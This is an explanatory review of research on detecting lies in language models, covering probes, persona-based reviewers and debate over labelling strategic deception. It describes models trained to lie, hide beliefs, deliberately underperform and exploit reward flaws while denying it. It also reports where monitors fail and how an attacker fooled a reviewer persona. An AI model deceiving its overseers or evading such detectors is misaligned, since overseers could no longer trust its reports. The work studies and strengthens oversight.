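### Arguments for known truths and falsehoods

In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, Davidson (2023) proposed using this plan against manipulation. An AI "persuader" would try to convince people of statements that researchers already knew to be true or false, and would earn a reward whenever it succeeded. A second AI would look for techniques that are more common in arguments for false statements than for true ones, and describe them in terms that people can check. A detector would then learn to recognize these techniques in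 new arguments, without being given the truth of their conclusions.

Davidson suggests starting with 500 truths and 500 falsehoods that are controversial or not obvious, with ten arguments for each. Suppose these 10,000 labelled arguments show that a certain emotional appeal is three times as common in arguments for falsehoods as in arguments for truths. If half of the claims people encounter are false, finding the appeal in an argument raises the probability that its claim is false from 50 to 75 per cent.

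The persuader and detector would then improve in turns. After every 100 conversations, the detector would learn any new techniques the persuader had found, and the persuader would then have to convince people using the improved detector. Developers would release the detector but not the persuader, so the detector should already recognize most of the techniques that other AI systems of the same generation could invent.

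Davidson had no experimental results and thought the benefits were hard to predict. Davidson also admitted that some tricks may work only in one setting, and that a system could manipulate people by omission. For example, if a chatbot never mentions anything good about a group, no single reply reveals the bias. In the comments, Wei Dai objected that philosophy has no list of settled truths from which to make labels. Lukas Finnveden replied that people presumably learned to reason about philosophy by applying habits from questions whose answers they could find out. Roger Dearnaley worried that the research would give fraudsters and autocrats tested techniques.

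### Models that make mistakes on cue

Researchers soon applied the plan to a model's internal states. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) took the false answers from a fictional character who is bad at addition. They fine-tuned eight open models, each with three styles of prompt, to judge sums as one of two characters would. The model judges a sum correctly if the prompt names Alice, but if it names Bob, the model accepts a sum only when the first digit of the answer is one too high. For Bob, "3 + 29 = 42" therefore counts as true.

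Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's sums, using the correct verdicts as labels. A probe could fit these labels by tracking either whether the sum is right or what the model is about to answer. Bob's sums distinguish the two kinds of probe, much as a hidden theft distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator. In the hardest test, they withheld all labels for Bob's sums and for hard sums. They trained the probes only on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number has at most two digits, and tested them on Bob's hard sums, in which it has at least four.

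The best probe, which used the difference between the average activations for true and false sums, reached an average AUC of 0.81 on Bob's hard sums. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, scored 0.74. The models' own answers reached 0.89 on Alice's hard sums, which they were trained to answer correctly. Two methods that find consistent patterns without true-or-false labels scored only 0.53 and 0.57 when trained on Alice's and Bob's sums together, so a small set of trusted labels was more useful than a larger unlabelled set.

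This is encouraging, because the probes mostly followed the truth when the model's answers did not. But the task may be unusually favourable to the probes. To answer as Bob, a model presumably has to work out the correct sum before changing its first digit. A model that repeats a memorized falsehood does not have to work out the truth first. Probes in later layers, closer to the output, also tended to depend more on which character was answering.

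Fabien Roger and colleagues' benchmarks for measurement tampering, also from 2023, are closer to the story of the guarded diamond. Their four text datasets contain several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A detector has to pick out the cases where all the measurements indicate success only because something has tampered with them. The techniques they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of a perfect score.

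### Probes trained on ordered lies

Researchers then turned from mistaken characters to deception. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused this training design and describe it in detail in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

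A system prompt tells the model that it is either an honest or a deceptive assistant, and a user asks for a fact. The researchers then insert a true fact without its last five words as the model's reply, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", so that the reply could still turn out true or false. The inserted words are identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and the probe receives only the activations on those words. The researchers label each example as honest or deceptive according to its system prompt.

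A probe that isn't given the system prompt can still pick up information about it, because a language model's activations at each word depend on the earlier text, including the system prompt. The probe can therefore learn to recognize an order to deceive, even when the model has not yet stated anything false.

Apollo's researchers tested the probes on quite different cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. According to *Did you lie?*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Apollo reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But the institute's researchers could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1 per cent of individual tokens in ordinary answers scored above it, although the probe judges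 a whole answer by its average score.

Setting the threshold on whole answers reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2 per cent. The corrected threshold must have been higher, so the original one had flagged more than 1 per cent of ordinary answers. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one in 15 of the corrected probe's alarms would be real, even if it worked as well in use as in the test.

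### Models trained to lie

Later in 2025, Liars' Bench tested detectors on both models instructed to lie and models fine-tuned to lie. According to *Did you lie?*, the Apollo probe did about as well as guessing in many of the benchmark's settings. The same was true of an older detector, which asks a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in how strongly its answers lean toward "yes" or "no".

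It was hard to tell whether the detectors or the test cases were at fault, because a fine-tuned model might not believe the opposite of what it claims. The AI Security Institute therefore built 13 new models with better evidence of hidden beliefs. One assumes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender.

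To make these models, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, collected responses to it, and had another model lightly edit them. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief, then fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. The reasoning is the privileged information because it can show that the model is lying when the final answer does not.

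The researchers trained a fresh detector for each model on ordered lies. They also tried a new kind of probe, which reads the model's activations while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers. The table gives median results for ordered lies about trivia and for the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

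| Detector | Balanced accuracy, ordered lies | Balanced accuracy, models trained to lie | AUC, ordered lies | AUC, models trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If its false alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, the Apollo probe caught about 71 per cent of the lies that models were told to tell, but only 5 per cent of the trained models' lies. Its AUC of 0.75 shows that its scores still contained some information about the trained models' lies. But a threshold chosen on ordinary conversation no longer separated those lies from honest answers, and in real use there would be no labelled lies for choosing a better one.

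The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. The researchers used the original system prompts to produce the same lies about gender without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, apparently because of the kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on those prompted lies, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

A separate AI judge that read the model's reasoning did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the judge because the researchers had selected the models for showing their hidden beliefs in their reasoning.

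Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, every detector was more accurate at detecting ordered lies in models with greater general ability. The researchers did not test whether this also holds for trained lies, because all 13 of their models trained to lie came from two similar base models.

### Probes that had learned about obedience

From its training, the Apollo probe could have learned to detect either lying or the instruction to lie. To separate these possibilities, Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions while playing characters who reject basic facts. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist would claim that the Moon landing was filmed in Hollywood, but as an ordinary assistant, it would say the landing was real. Their dataset has 8,916 such responses from 15 characters.

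If each answer keeps its original system prompt, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the conspiracy theorist's prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after that prompt, so that only the answers differed. In another test, a correct answer violated a formatting instruction and a wrong one followed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model would give either "(13)" or "[11]".

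The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe trained on | Original prompts | Both answers under the character's prompt | True answers disobey formatting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth (Apollo) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
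| Replies to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, including ordered falsehoods (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several probes that did well in the first column did worse than guessing in the second. The probe in the fourth row was trained on honest and dishonest replies that shared a system prompt, so it could not rely on the prompt, and its performance hardly declined. But it did very badly in the last column. It apparently classified disobedience as dishonesty, perhaps because a model trained to be honest usually disobeys that training when it lies.

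Von Klinski and colleagues addressed this by adding training questions for which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. They included both a right and a wrong answer to each question and labelled the answers by whether they were correct. The obedient answer is then the false one, so a probe that tracks obedience gets these examples wrong. The perfect score on the formatting test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that problem. The 0.976 under the characters' prompts is better evidence, since the training examples contained no such characters.

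Bajwa and Poesio took a similar precaution with sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. In 29 per cent of their honest examples, the user was right and the model agreed. A probe that had learned only to recognize agreement would mislabel those examples as sycophantic.

Other shortcuts probably remain. With the newer model Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to expose shortcuts, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed a character's prompt. Their AUCs also do not show how many lies a probe would catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

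### When the detector moves to new data

False alarms are the main concern in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI. A probe trained on a small set of answers labelled "truthful" or "deceptive" sends a model's suspicious answers to an expensive, trusted expert, and a cheaper reviewer judges the rest. The reviewers' judgements are then used to train the model. Training a model on a detector's verdicts can change what the detector measures, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to be honest.

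The probe worked well when its labels came from the same dataset as the answers it classified. The table shows the share of honest answers it wrongly flagged as deceptive when the researchers set it to catch 90 per cent of the deceptive ones.

| Labels for the probe | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same dataset as the test | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Two other datasets | 3.7% and 14% | 43% to 67% |

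Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are deceptive. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, the probe sends reviewers about 28 honest answers along with 450 deceptive ones. At 67 per cent, it sends about 6,400 honest answers, and reviewers lose most of the time the probe would have saved them.

Even the source of the training text mattered. When a probe trained on text written by leading AI models was set to catch most of an 8-billion-parameter model's lies, it also flagged more than half of that model's truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a detector on the model's own answers if it will judge those answers.

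Larger models again did better. With the probe set to catch 99 per cent of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34 per cent for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14 per cent for one with 405 billion. But anyone who reads the conversations in this dataset can tell which answers are lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that an ordinary AI monitor that reads the text would do better than a probe. Their study is more informative about how much worse results get when the dataset changes than about lies that leave no sign in the text.

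### Training a second personality

A detector can also be a modified copy of the model that explains what it finds, whereas a probe gives only a score. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an "honest persona" as a LoRA correction to the model's weights. They switch the correction on only after the main model has answered, so training the persona cannot change the main model's answers. The persona reviews the answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

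To make the labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two system prompts for each task, a neutral one and one that encouraged a particular fault. The second might, for example, tell the model not to upset the author of an essay it was reviewing. Claude then judged the model's answers, knowing both prompts and which one had produced each answer. Dietz and colleagues chose this method because a persona trained on reviews by someone who saw only the answers might just learn to imitate such a reviewer.

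As with the staged thefts, a persona could still learn to imitate the better-informed judge by predicting what Claude would conclude from the two prompts. The researchers tried to limit this by keeping only examples in which the model seemed aware of its fault and the fault was not obvious from the prompt or the answer. They concede they do not know what the model was thinking.

Their main test used a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward system and never admit it. For instance, the model might add a country's population in brackets because it had learned that this raises its score. None of the persona's training examples mentioned these flaws.

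| Reviewer | Faulty answers caught | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model without the persona | 0% | 0% |
| Original Llama model | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Honest persona, trained without topics related to reward hacking | 96.3% | 4.4% |

The persona often named the specific flaw the model had exploited, which an outsider could not easily have guessed. This is good evidence that it drew on something the model had learned. The reported results may be somewhat inflated, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four wordings of the review request for each configuration and reported the best. Part of the persona's advantage over the original Llama model may also come from practice at reviewing, since the original model had not been trained as a reviewer.

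The persona also did fairly well on other unfamiliar faults. With the smaller model Qwen3-14B, its accuracy was 93.9 per cent on topics from its training and 90.6 per cent on new ones, while a linear probe's accuracy fell from 88.2 to 81.0 per cent. These figures do not show how many faults each would catch at the same false-alarm rate.

Invented statistics were a clear exception, as personas that had not trained on them were very bad at detecting them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, the activations may contain little for a persona to detect, but personas succeeded after training on this topic, which suggests that the activations contain something useful.

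An automated attacker could also fool the persona by telling it to approve harmful answers, which took four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about noticing such attacks to the review request let one model withstand 50 attempts but made no difference for another.

### Is an ordered lie deception?

All these studies rely on the experimenters' knowledge of what they told or trained the model to do. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, doubt that this knowledge is enough to label the kind of deception that matters most. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

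1. The most serious risk is strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.
2. To measure how well a detector finds strategic deception, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
3. The right label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.
4. Researchers can know how they prompted or trained a model without knowing either of these.
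5. So their knowledge of the prompt or the training does not by itself settle the label.

Judging whether a language model is being deceptive has been compared to judging whether a dog is deceiving its owner. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays once it is outside. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation becomes more likely. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing what its audience seems to know, but a single false answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

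Experimenters may also mistake role-play for lying. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, that cast it as the guard of a secret facility and had the president ask about a security breach. Gemini denied the breach, as a liar would, but its reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When asked who would be most likely to write prompts like this, it often named an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, like an actor who speaks false lines on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

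A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get the model to admit that it wasn't. After the MASK prompts, one request to stop role-playing was almost always enough to get the model to admit the truth. In both cases, the model contradicts what it would normally say about itself, so a simple labelling rule would count both as lies, even though the model that claims to be Qwen may be sincerely mistaken.

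Smith and colleagues' example from Liars' Bench is the clearest case of a doubtful label. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, explains that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. The benchmark labels a wrong letter as a lie if the model otherwise knows the answer. When Smith and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, so it was probably not trying to deceive anyone.

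Wrong labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If a fine-tuned model gives a false answer as a reflex and the answer is labeled as strategic deception, a good detector of strategic deception will score worse for correctly not flagging it. A detector that recognizes role-play may score well even when there is no deception to detect. The argument therefore casts doubt on both the reported successes and the reported failures, but it does not show that detection is impossible.

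### Replies to the argument

One response is to look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is playing a character. They justify this on safety grounds, because a falsehood can mislead users regardless of why the model produced it.

This makes the labels easier to set but changes the detector's purpose. A model can mislead people with carefully chosen true statements, which a falsehood detector would miss. Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and applying the detector to its answers. They add that it is still hard to tell what the model believes, since a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

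Some uses of a detector don't require labels about what the model believes. *Did you lie?* distinguishes a "weak hope", that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs. Under the weak hope, researchers can build a model that does something harmful and test whether the detector helps auditors catch it. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general would still be useful. This reasoning seems sound for routine auditing, but it does not justify treating a detector's failure to flag a model as evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

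The AI Security Institute tried to answer the objection more directly by checking its models' beliefs. Besides reading the models' reasoning, the researchers gave them new tasks in which the hidden belief would matter, such as translations that depend on the user's gender. The models with beliefs about gender acted on them in 60 per cent of cases for one base model and 78 per cent for the other. The models that deliberately did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94 per cent of new problems, which is hard to explain if they had only learned an automatic response to a few familiar questions.

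These checks work only when a model's beliefs leave some evidence. As *Did you lie?* acknowledges, proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some other method can expose. Smith and colleagues think labels from written reasoning are sound for current models. But future models may deceive without writing down their plans, and a detector could pass every test by recognizing only signs of written plans.

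Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Machine-learning systems often generalize from easy cases to hard ones, and the probes on Alice's sums did. But the Apollo probe did not generalize to the AI Security Institute's trained models, and probes trained on one of FAR.AI's datasets raised many false alarms on another. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors might generalize this way, but point out that researchers would still need some confidently labelled cases of strategic deception to find out.

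Their argument applies differently to the two error rates. If deception is rare in ordinary use, a detector's false-alarm rate is close to the share of randomly chosen answers it flags, which developers can measure without settling what counts as deception. They cannot use a random sample to measure the share of strategic deceptions it catches, because the sample would contain very few and nobody could be sure which they were.
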